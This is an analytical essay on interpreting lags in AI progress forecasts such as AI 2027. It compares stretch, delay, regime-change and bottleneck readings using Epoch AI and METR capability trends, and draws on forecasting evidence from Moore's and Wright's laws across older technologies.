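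Halving both rates gives x = t/2 and y = t²/8, which is the forecast at half speed. If only the growth of computing power halves, then x = t/2 and y = t²/4, so computing power runs at 0.5 of the forecast pace and software at 0.71. This can change the order of events. In the forecast, computing power reaches 4 units in month 4, shortly before software reaches 10 units in month 4.5. When only computing power's growth is halved, software reaches 10 in month 6.3 and computing power doesn't reach 4 until month 8.

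Slowing software research instead of the chips also gives y = t²/4. Anyone who tracked only the software would see the same 0.71 in both cases and couldn't tell which input had slowed.

Real companies already have a stock of chips, so a slowdown takes a while to affect their software. If computing power starts at 4 units and its growth then halves, the software's pace is 0.87 after four months and still 0.77 after 20. This matters for *AI 2027* because its forecasters expect computing power to grow more slowly in the coming years. In this example, such a slowdown shows up at once in the figures for chips but only gradually in the quality of the software, so a grader who watched only the software would notice it late.

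Some evidence suggests that AI's inputs have recently changed speed separately, though the change was toward faster progress. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration it found at Anthropic. METR tentatively estimated that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If that's right, research sped up without a matching change in computing power, so no single constant describes both.

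A stretch can also fail when some events keep their calendar dates. Suppose a forecast has AI advancing one unit a month until a new data center opens in month 12 and doubles the speed. The forecast reaches 28 units in month 20. If researchers work at half the expected speed, a stretch moves that date to month 40. But the data center still opens in month 12. AI has advanced six units by then and advances one unit a month afterward, so it reaches 28 in month 34. The stretch is six months too late because it also delays the data center, which opened on time.

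### What the two gradings can settle

The gradings of *AI 2027* show how much these distinctions matter. The AI Futures Project put the multiplier at about 0.65 at the end of 2025, nine months after the scenario came out in April. That means progress was about 5.9 months into the scenario, or about 3.1 months behind. Each row below gives a multiplier of 0.65 in month 9. The last column shows when a milestone due in month 21 (January 2027), when the scenario's takeoff begins, would arrive.

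| Reading that gives 0.65 in month 9 | Multiplier in month 16 | Milestone due in month 21 arrives in |
|---|---|---|
| Stretch at 0.65 | 0.65 | month 32 (December 2027) |
| Fixed delay of 3.1 months | 0.80 | month 24 (April 2027) |
| Regime change after month 3, to a speed of 0.475 | 0.57 | month 41 (September 2028) |
| Saturation, with four-month doublings and a ceiling at 5.2 times the start | 0.51 | never |
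| Bottleneck, with half the indicators on time and half at 0.3 | 0.65 | month 21 or month 70, depending on what the milestone needs |

A single multiplier can determine only one unknown, which is k for a stretch or d for a delay. For the regime change, it determines neither the starting month nor the new speed, because many combinations of the two give 0.65 in month 9. The bottleneck's average stays at 0.65 permanently, so no number of later averages could distinguish it from a stretch.

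The August 2026 regrading, in month 16, gave about 0.75, within a range of 0.7 to 0.9. This estimate is evidence against the two rows with a falling multiplier. The 0.75 lies between the 0.65 for a stretch and the 0.80 for a delay, somewhat closer to the delay.

A better comparison leaves out the first nine months, which both readings already fit. A multiplier of 0.75 in month 16 puts AI 12 months into the scenario. AI therefore covered about 6.2 months of the scenario in the seven months between the gradings, a pace of 0.88. The pace would have stayed at 0.65 under a pure stretch and risen to 1 under a pure delay. The figures also fit a third possibility, a real speedup in early 2026 from 0.65 to 0.88 of the scenario's pace, in which case the milestone arrives around month 26.

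These figures are too uncertain to settle the question. Part of the 6.2 months may be an artifact, because the graders changed their indicators between the two gradings. The pace between the gradings also depends on which value in the August range is used. Replacing 0.75 with 0.7 gives a pace of 0.76, and replacing it with 0.9 gives 1.22.

The answer is just as sensitive to the first grading. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 0.75 for 2025, and a multiplier of 0.75 at both gradings is a perfect stretch. The bottom of the graders' range, 0.58, gives a pace of 0.97 between the gradings, which is almost a perfect delay. Choosing between two reasonable ways of averaging the 2025 results can therefore reverse the answer.

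An earlier check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, put the lag at about one month in month 6. With the two gradings, the lags are one, three and four months in months 6, 9 and 16. A stretch at 0.65 would give lags of about two, three and five and a half months, and a delay would give the same lag each time. The measured lag instead tripled in three months and then grew by only one month over the next seven, probably because different people graded different things.

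It takes a long time for the multiplier to distinguish a stretch from a delay. If two forecasters agree on 0.65 in month 9, but one expects a stretch and the other a delay, their expected multipliers differ by 0.35 × (1 − 9/t) in month t. The difference is 0.15 in month 16 and reaches 0.2, the width of the August range, only in month 21, when the milestone was originally due. If the delay reading is correct, the milestone arrives about three months later.

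### Observations that separate the readings

The easiest improvement is to keep the same indicators and grade each new period separately. Under a stretch, the pace in each period stays at k. After a fixed delay, it returns to 1. After a regime change, it moves straight to the new speed, while the cumulative figure drifts there slowly. Under saturation, the pace falls from one period to the next.

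Short periods are noisy, though. METR's 95% interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress at a doubling every four months, while the stretch and the delay differ by only about two and a half months of lag in month 16. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the model was slightly above the trend at 50% reliability but well within the confidence interval, and roughly on the trend at 80%. One new model can't show whether the growth rate has changed. It may also get harder to tell as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

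Comparing forecasts that look different distances ahead can also help tell a stretch from a delay. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions by forecasters, researchers, company leaders and himself. He concluded that readers should have expected what company leaders predicted for six months ahead to take six to 18 months. An overrun like that could mean that everything takes up to three times as long, or that everything arrives up to a year late. Both rules give the same range for a six-month prediction, but for a two-year prediction the first gives up to six years and the second up to three. Six-month predictions alone therefore can't show which rule to use for longer ones.

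A jump in an indicator can be a one-off gain or a sign of faster growth, depending on what follows it. In Anthropic's staff surveys, coding uplift rose from 1.25 times with one model to 4 times with Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model released seven months later. Forecasters track the uplift minus 1, the part that AI adds, which rose from 0.25 to 3. If that rise reflects the current growth rate, the doubling time is about two months. But the AI Futures Project noted that Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend for Anthropic's models. It calculated the doubling time as if the model had arrived when the trend predicted, and got three and a half months. This treats much of the jump as a one-off gain of about five months, the opposite of a fixed delay.

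The two doubling times lead to quite different dates. Kokotajlo's middle estimate was that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20. Getting there from 4 takes 2.7 more doublings, which is about five months at the faster rate and nine at the slower one. (The forecasters think Anthropic's employees probably overestimate their uplift, so neither figure is a forecast.)

Data from later models could distinguish a single step from a new growth rate. Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He argues that this explanation fails once the company's unreleased models are included, because they continue the faster climb. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

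Two dated values can serve a similar purpose for a model of AI progress. Lifland and colleagues' simulation gave at most a 4% chance that AI would speed up overall progress by 1.7 times as early as November 2026. When METR's report implied that it had, they kept only the simulated histories that matched. In those histories, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI, was February 2027. They then also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, which moved the dates later because the two values together implied slower growth than the November value alone.

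None of this detects a bottleneck, which shows up only when someone measures different kinds of work separately. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* compares time horizons on different software tasks. On tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, the horizon at 50% reliability seems to be around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, while the writer had expected only about four times. If the horizon doubles every four months, a factor of 20 is about 17 months of progress and a factor of four is about eight months. On randomly chosen tasks from inside AI companies, the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's, which puts it roughly four to six months behind.

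Whether such a gap is growing matters as much as its size. If the gap is constant on an exponential trend, one kind of work follows the other by a fixed number of months, which a forecaster can add to her date. If the gap is growing, the two kinds of work are progressing at different speeds, and the slower one needs its own multiplier. Redwood Research treats the gap for companies' internal tasks as constant for now, since it doesn't seem to be growing rapidly. For the easily checked tasks, one comparison doesn't settle whether the gap is growing. This matters for the Automated Coder, because replacing a company's engineers also means doing the work that is hard to check.

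## Measured trends in AI capability since 2023

Trend data measure the pace of AI progress without comparing it to a forecast. On most measures with enough history, AI has progressed 1.4 to 3 times as fast since 2024 as it did before, depending on the measure and the method.

### The break in the Epoch Capabilities Index

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen along roughly two straight lines, at 8.3 points a year before 8 April 2024 and 15.5 points a year after it. Epoch AI fitted two connected lines to the 17 record scores among 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the change in slope and kept the one with the smallest errors.

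Two lines will always fit better than one, so a fair test has to penalize the extra flexibility. Two standard scores that do this, AIC and BIC, both favored two lines. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines beat one 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% of the time on BIC. That is decent evidence from 17 points, but the size and date of the speed-up remain uncertain. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the size and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. A similar fit to METR's time horizons gave a smaller speed-up of 40%, in October 2024.

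A later analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to 1 September 2026, grouped models by whether they are reasoning models instead of by date. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024. The best score among reasoning models has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models.

When o1-mini came out, the trend line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 points and the older trend line at 132.6. The 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the older rate. So AI got a one-off gain and a faster rate of progress at about the same time, and the faster rate has mattered more. By June 2026, the reasoning line had reached 162 points, while the older line would have reached 144 if extended. The initial jump accounts for only about a quarter of that 18-point difference.

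The jump may also explain why the first analysis found a break in April 2024, five months before any reasoning model existed. The line for reasoning models, extended backward, crosses the older line in February 2024. An analysis that requires the two lines to meet will therefore tend to place the break before the jump, and probably no event in April 2024 explains it.

One weakness of the comparison is that the two lines overlap for less than six months. Epoch AI counts every model after OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as a reasoning model, so nobody knows how fast non-reasoning models would have improved since then.

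A comparison with the trend on a single date can be noisy. On 1 September 2026 the record was still 162.5, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June, and the trend line had reached 165, so AI was about two months behind its trend. The best score on Epoch AI's *GPT-5.1* page is now 173. The trend projected 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range from 164 to 174, so AI is now about four months ahead. Part of that lead may come from changes in the scale. GPT-5.1 had 149.6 points in the September data and has 151 on the newer page, and subtracting the difference cuts the lead to three months.

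### METR's doubling times

METR originally estimated that AI time horizons doubled every seven months. For Time Horizon 1.1, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models and published doubling times for several periods. The last column below shows how long AI would take, at the newer rate, to go from a horizon of one working week (40 hours) to one working year (2,000 hours).

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year | From a week to a year |
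|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 3.0 years |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold | 2.0 years |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.4 years |

(The first row of Time Horizon 1.1 borrows the original estimates for the oldest models, such as GPT-2, because METR did not test those again.)

Measured growth is faster in later periods, as we'd expect if progress has sped up. But the estimate starting in 2024 relies on fewer models, and METR published no confidence interval for its 89-day doubling time. The intervals for the doubling time since 2023, 129 to 211 days on the original tasks and 107 to 161 days on the new ones, overlap considerably.

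Changing the tasks affects the measured trend as much as changing the period. With the new tasks, horizon estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and that the new set is better overall. For a forecaster who expected the horizon to double every four months, growth since 2023 across nearly the same AI systems gives a pace multiplier of 0.74 on the original tasks and 0.93 on the new ones.

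Doublings of the time horizon may also not represent equal gains in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose with length roughly as METR assumes. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

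On the original tasks, GPT-4 had a time horizon of about five minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 30 minutes in October 2024, a doubling about every eight months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached almost five hours in November 2025, a doubling every four months. This acceleration is probably more impressive because the earlier gains covered a range that Fithian found easy, while the later gains covered a harder one.

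Errors in the human task times matter less for the trend than for the individual horizons. METR treats these times as known exactly, although it has to estimate many of them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for that uncertainty, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is nearly five months of progress at four months per doubling. Such an error acts like a fixed delay or lead. But if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the doubling time could change too. ErnestScribbler needs more of METR's data to test this.

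### Eight curves, scored on later data

Two straight lines are one guess about the shape of progress. In the April 2026 study, Epoch AI compared eight candidate curves on four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, on which steady doubling is a straight line
- a mathematics index that combines several benchmarks, from competition problems to the very hard FrontierMath
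- an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems

Epoch AI tested the curves with a hindcast. For the ECI, it fitted all eight curves to the data up to June 2024 and measured how far each one missed later models. It then added the next model, fitted the curves again, and repeated this until it had used all the data. The first cutoffs for the other measures were January 2024 for the time horizon, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI scored predictions at several distances, up to a year ahead, but chose six months as the main one before seeing the results. Six months is far enough ahead to count as forecasting, and a longer distance would have left too little data to score.

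Here is what each curve would mean for someone dating later milestones.

| Curve | How the speed behaves | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | constant since the start | Recent gains are noise, so use the long-run average |
| Two separate lines, for reasoning models and others | a jump, then a new constant speed | Drop the old speed, and don't expect the jump to repeat |
| Line with at most one bend | changes once, on a date the data pick | Use the speed after the bend |
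| Line with a logarithmic term | rises, but by less and less | Milestones come slightly earlier than on a straight line |
| Quadratic | rises by the same amount each year | The waits between milestones shrink steadily |
| Power law | rises at a rate that depends on the fitted exponent | Anything from nearly straight to very steep |
| Exponential | rises by the same percentage each year | The time horizon's doubling time itself halves at regular intervals |
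| Hyperbolic | rises without limit towards a fixed date | Every milestone, however distant, arrives before that date |

The two separate lines fit the data best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The line for reasoning models started with a jump and was two to three times as steep as the other. Several accelerating curves also fit each measure well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

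On WeirdML, a single straight line over the whole period fit best. This may be because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused their recent training on those conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the reasoning models, which isn't much for detecting a break.

Epoch AI checked the results by preparing the data in four ways, such as keeping only record-setting models or using all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One version estimated a value for every day between launches, because otherwise companies that release models more often would seem to be progressing faster. The main conclusions held in all four. Epoch AI also dropped individual data points to see whether a different curve would fit best, and often found more than one plausible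 candidate.

A test six months ahead can reject a bad curve, but it has little power to distinguish between two decent ones. Suppose one forecaster expects the ECI to rise 14 points a year indefinitely, and another expects the annual rate to start at 14 points and increase steadily by 4 points each year. After six months their forecasts differ by half a point, which is too little to detect because the 90% range around Epoch AI's trend line extends three to five points on either side. After three years they differ by 18 points, more than a year of progress. The eight curves are therefore quite informative about 2027 but not very informative about 2029.

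Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection to all the curves, arguing that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size. One more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but one more point on a capability scale might be a small improvement or a large one. Whether progress is linear or accelerating then depends partly on the scale, since stretching its upper end turns a straight line into an accelerating curve.

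This objection is a serious problem for the gradual curves in the table but less of one for a sudden break. A smooth change of scale multiplies the speeds just before and just after the break by the same number, so their ratio stays the same. The pace multiplier isn't affected because it compares dates, which don't change when the levels are relabeled.

### Is the faster trend a one-off gain?

The three measures that accelerated did so at about the time companies changed how they train and run models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it tries to solve problems and gets rewarded for succeeding. Over a few months in 2024, companies began using much more reinforcement learning after pretraining, having models write out their reasoning, and letting them use more computation on each answer. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of these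 changes.

The case for a one-off gain rests mainly on how companies divide their training budgets. Reinforcement learning started from a small share of a model's training computation, so a company could increase it many times over just by moving chips away from pretraining. According to notes in Epoch AI's data, reinforcement learning used about 10% as much computation as pretraining for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. xAI's launch slide for Grok 4, three months later, implied 100%, though Epoch AI placed the true figure somewhere between the two. With a fixed budget, going from 10% to 100% gives 5.5 times as much reinforcement learning. After that, moving chips can at most double it, so it can grow only about as fast as the total budget. On this view, progress should slow once reinforcement learning has caught up with pretraining.

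Suppose the catch-up ended in mid-November 2026, with the ECI trend at 168, and the score then rose at the old rate of about 6 points a year. The old line would have stood at about 146, so AI would be 3.4 years ahead of it. Like a fixed delay in reverse, this would bring every later milestone forward by 3.4 years, whether it was one year away or ten. If the faster rate of 14 points a year continued instead, each additional year would bring all later milestones forward by another 1.2 years.

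Some evidence points to a gain of this kind. The jump in Epoch AI's best-fitting curve is a one-off gain, and progress didn't speed up on WeirdML, which companies haven't targeted with this kind of training. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks part of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. If a new method made progress easier, its easiest gains presumably came first.

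The main evidence for a lasting change is that the expected slowdown has not happened. If reinforcement learning had nearly caught up with pretraining by mid-2025, growth in the ECI should have slowed by now. Instead, the record score kept rising at about the same rate until June 2026, and the latest scores are above the trend line. However, reinforcement learning may have caught up later at other companies than at xAI.

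Reinforcement learning also hasn't produced a single large boost. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported having thought that scaling it up might bring eight-hour time horizons by August 2025, but GPT-5, the leading model that month, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Greenblatt noted that much larger training runs had brought no very large jumps, but put the doubling time for horizons at 135 days in 2025, against 185 in 2024 and 210 in earlier years. Progress was therefore still about 50% faster than in the past. Eight-hour horizons arrived about six months after GPT-5, with Claude Opus 4.6.

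The same argument has started again over newer data from Anthropic. METR's graph for the company shows its models gaining 29 points a year on the ECI scale, about twice the general trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots the graph and suggests that scores jumped substantially when the company built its larger Mythos models, then rose 1.63 times as steeply as before. A jump followed by a steeper slope fits the data quite well, unlike a jump alone. A forecaster who accepts that reading would bring all milestones forward once for the jump, then use a growth rate well below 29 points a year.

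On balance, the record so far favors a lasting change. The catch-up argument could still be right about reinforcement learning, because another source of speed, such as AI's help with research, could have taken over and hidden a slowdown there. The ECI's slope alone can't show whether that has happened. Forecasts for the next year or so should therefore use the current rate, and longer forecasts should include a real chance of a return to a slower one.

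### When the tasks run out

Measuring any of these trends requires tasks hard enough to test the best models. If a model succeeds on almost everything METR gives it, its time horizon is longer than the longest tasks, and METR has to estimate it by extrapolating the fitted curve.

In early 2026, there were signs that time horizons were becoming harder to measure. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of about five hours and 20 minutes, and the top of its confidence interval was 2.3 times the estimate. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours and the top of the interval was 5.5 times that. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the benchmark nearly saturated and the current range very hard to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most tasks in the original calculation took people eight hours or less. METR had timed people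 on only five of the 31 longer tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and used estimates for the rest. In May, it added its warning about horizons above 16 hours.

A chart can flatten because a test has run out of hard enough tasks or because progress has slowed, and a forecaster has to be able to tell which. If the tasks have run out, the best models solve nearly all of them, the upper end of the confidence interval rises sharply, and harder tests still show gains. In a real slowdown, many tasks remain unsolved, the estimates stay fairly precise, and scores flatten on several different tests.

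The first pattern fits 2026 much better. The best ECI score rose from 158.6 in March to 162.5 in June, while METR's tasks were becoming less precise. A missing measurement isn't evidence of a slowdown either. After its May update, METR had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, but it cited limited capacity and cautioned against treating its list as complete.

Mistaking the end of the tasks for the end of progress would distort a pace multiplier. Suppose a model's true horizon is 40 hours, but a grader writes down 16 because METR's tasks can't show more. That hides 1.3 doublings, or about five months of progress at a doubling every four months. The grader would then slow down the rest of the forecast because of a fault in the measurement. (It might also tempt someone to fit an S-curve, though METR sees no sign of the growth slowing and warns that such fits are very unstable.)

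The ECI has a milder version of the problem. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, so scores become less certain the further they are above GPT-5's. The 90% interval was about three points wide for o1 and more than six points wide for Claude Fable 5.

In November 2026, METR extended its measurements when Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks, and the trend continued. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the time horizon is still doubling about every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, which is already well past the 24 hours that Cotra forecast in January for the end of the year but 1.3 doublings short of the 100 hours in her March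 revision.

### Progress on work that is hard to check

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning well because computers can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgment, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the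 highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

These results are snapshots, so they don't show whether the gap between the two kinds of work is growing.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times longer than Google's. If a factor of 33 stayed constant, work inside the companies would lag the extrapolations by five doublings, or about 20 months at four months per doubling. But Naam found that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026.

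The evidence for that slower rate is still thin. It covers four months at one company, and the long horizons in the comparison are estimates that Naam derived from ECI scores. Naam's critics also point out that Anthropic, which has published little comparable data, may be far ahead of both companies. Redwood Research estimated a much smaller gap, with horizons on companies' internal tasks only two or three times shorter than METR's. The two estimates use different baselines, and Naam's is for higher reliability, which may explain some of the difference. Taken at face value, they differ by more than a year of progress in how far real work lags behind the benchmarks.

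## Forecasting tests across dozens of technologies

AI's record is only a few years long, so it can't show what usually happens after a technology has a slow year. Researchers have used the longer records of older technologies to run thousands of hindcasts like the ones Epoch AI ran on its eight curves. The results suggest that a technology that falls behind its trend usually doesn't catch up, but that it keeps improving at close to its old speed. A forecaster should therefore restart from the level the technology has reached and lower the technology's expected speed by much less than one slow year suggests. This advice is weaker for AI because its record is short and its progress differs from that of the older technologies in several ways.

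### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use his name for a broader rule, under which the cost of a technology falls by the same percentage every year. If p₀ is the starting cost and p_t the cost after t years, then

p_t = p₀ × e^(μt).

The constant μ is the drift, the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost. A drift of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 10% a year, and a drift of −0.50 means it falls by 39%.

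Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of aeroplanes in 1936, linked progress to production instead. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Early studies often put the fall at about 20% per doubling.

The two laws differ on what happens when people put less effort into a technology. Suppose cumulative production has been doubling every two years and now doubles every three. Under Wright's law, the cost passes through the same values in the same order, but each step takes 50% longer, which is an exact time stretch. Under Moore's law, the cost depends only on the date, so slower production doesn't affect it.

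Most tests of these laws draw on the Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and collaborators built at the Santa Fe Institute from research articles, government reports and market research. It contains yearly costs for products as different as beer, transistors and polystyrene, and production figures for most of them. Nagy's team took whatever usable series they could find, so the database isn't a representative sample of technologies.

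### Which law forecasts better

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six laws for predicting costs on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. For one year after another in each series, they fitted each law to the earlier data and forecast the later costs. They scored each forecast by the logarithm of its ratio to the true cost, so forecasting twice the true cost counts as the same size of error as forecasting half of it.

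Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind but slightly worse over long horizons. A law based only on annual production, which captures economies of scale, did worse over short horizons. A law proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, which combines Moore's and Wright's, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

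But errors varied only about a tenth as much from one law to another as from one technology to another. For a typical technology, the square root of the error grew linearly with forecast distance, at about 2.5% a year, so the error itself grew faster and faster.

Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that if cumulative production grows by a constant percentage each year, a rule based on production and a rule based on time give the same forecasts. This explains the near tie, because Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every series. For transistors, cost fell by an average of 39% a year while cumulative production grew by 79% a year. Dividing the logarithmic rate of cost change by that of production growth gives a Wright exponent of −0.86, and estimating the exponent directly gives −0.85.

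Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, gave Wright's law a more favorable test. They applied it to yearly changes in the cost and production of 51 technologies and used the true future production, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. Wright's law still did only slightly better than Moore's law.

Part of the reason is that a running total smooths out fluctuations. If production grows by about 10% a year and that rate typically varies by 10 percentage points, the growth rate of cumulative production varies by only about two percentage points. That makes cumulative production almost indistinguishable from the passage of time.

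So these tests contain too few cases of slowing effort to show whether a technology's progress slows as a result. A little evidence favours Moore's law. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Magee and colleagues, which found that costs kept falling exponentially even in fields where the yearly number of patents, its stand-in for experience, had not grown exponentially. Someone who wants to stretch an AI forecast because investment has slowed needs other evidence that progress depends on investment.

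### Does a technology catch up after a slow year?

Moore's law describes a smooth curve, but real costs fluctuate. There are two standard assumptions about how a fluctuation affects costs in later years. In both formulas below, y_t is the logarithm of the cost in year t.

Fixed line: y_t = y₀ + μt + e_t

Random walk with drift: y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

The term e_t is a temporary deviation from a fixed line, while the random-walk shock n_t adds to the previous year's cost level and so carries over into every later year.

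Suppose a chemical gets about 10% cheaper every year, and then a shortage of raw materials keeps its cost flat for a year. If the cost fluctuates around a fixed trend line, a forecaster should expect it to return to the line by falling nearly 20% the following year. If the cost follows a random walk with drift, she should expect the usual 10% fall from the current cost, which leaves the chemical about a year behind its old path.

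A permanent lag of constant size is a fixed delay. Under the fixed line, the whole lag disappears, which is more optimistic than any of the five readings of a shortfall. Neither assumption gives a time stretch, because in a time stretch the lag keeps growing.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the random walk on a larger collection of series. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. From each possible starting year, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes, added it to the current cost once for each year ahead, and compared the forecast with the actual cost. This gave 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

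The random walk with drift forecast better on average than a fixed line, especially a few years ahead. Forecast accuracy is the main evidence on whether shocks last, because most of the series are too short for the usual statistical tests. Nagy and colleagues had used fixed lines, and one of their forecasts shows the weakness of the method. Solar power had recently become more expensive because of material costs, so their forecast began with a sharp drop back to the trend line in its first year. But they found that fixed lines gave more stable errors.

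### How large the errors should be

If costs follow a random walk with drift, a forecaster can calculate how far off she is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond derived this formula:

expected squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

Here τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift, and K is the volatility, or how much a single year's change typically differs from the drift. Forecasters estimate K from the same m changes.

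The first τ in the last bracket comes from future shocks, which accumulate each year even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift, which a longer record reduces. If the estimate is off by one percentage point, the forecast is off by about ten points after ten years. This error grows in proportion to the forecast distance, and the formula gives squared error, so the term grows with the square of the distance. The factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) allows for the difficulty of estimating volatility from a few data points. It is 2 for five changes and 1.15 for sixteen.

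For a chemical with a volatility of 0.06 and five yearly changes on record, the formula gives a typical forecast error of about 10% one year ahead and 30% five years ahead. At five years, future shocks and uncertainty about the drift contribute equally to the error, and beyond that the drift uncertainty contributes more.

The actual errors grew with how far ahead the forecast reached, much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it implies. When Farmer and Lafond used longer records of eight, twelve and sixteen yearly changes, the errors shrank about as much as they would if drifts were constant. If technologies often changed speed permanently, old data would mislead, and short records should have forecast better.

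A forecaster who applies a time stretch by slowing all future progress to last year's pace is estimating the drift from a single year. If she knows the volatility, her expected squared error five years ahead is 30K², compared with 10K² if she uses five years of data. Her typical error is therefore about 1.7 times as large with one year of data as with five, and ten years ahead it is 1.9 times as large. Farmer and Lafond didn't test a one-year record, because their formula has no finite value with so few data points, but in all their results for longer records, using more data reduced the error.

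### One slow year in five

Suppose a technology keeps exactly to its forecast for four years, then achieves only 65% of the expected progress in the fifth. The new drift is the average of the five yearly changes:

(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.65) ÷ 5 = 0.93.

The expected speed is now 93% of the old one. After five years, the technology has covered 4.65 years of the forecast path. The table shows when it would reach two later milestones under different assumptions.

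| Assumption | Milestone due in year 10 | Milestone due in year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to the old line | year 10 | year 20 |
| Restarts from today's level at the old speed | year 10.4 | year 20.4 |
| Restarts from today's level at 93% of the old speed | year 10.8 | year 21.5 |
| Restarts from today's level at 65% of the old speed | year 13.2 | year 28.6 |

The third row uses Farmer and Lafond's method, which treats the lost four months as permanent and the slow year as weak evidence about the future. The resulting delay to the distant milestone is a year and a half, compared with more than eight years if all progress slows to 65% speed.

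The slow year is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown because such years are common and most are ordinary fluctuations. In the 53 series, technologies that improved faster also fluctuated more, with a volatility of roughly 0.02 plus three-quarters of the drift. If yearly changes follow a bell curve, as Farmer and Lafond assume, a typical technology makes 65% or less of its average yearly progress in about one year out of three.

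### When the whole record is short

The 93% depends on four good years of data. If the record is shorter, one slow year makes up a larger share of it and should change the forecast more.

| Yearly changes on record, one of them at 65% | New speed | Time needed for the next five years of the forecast path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 7.7 years |
| 2 | 83% | 6.1 years |
| 3 | 88% | 5.7 years |
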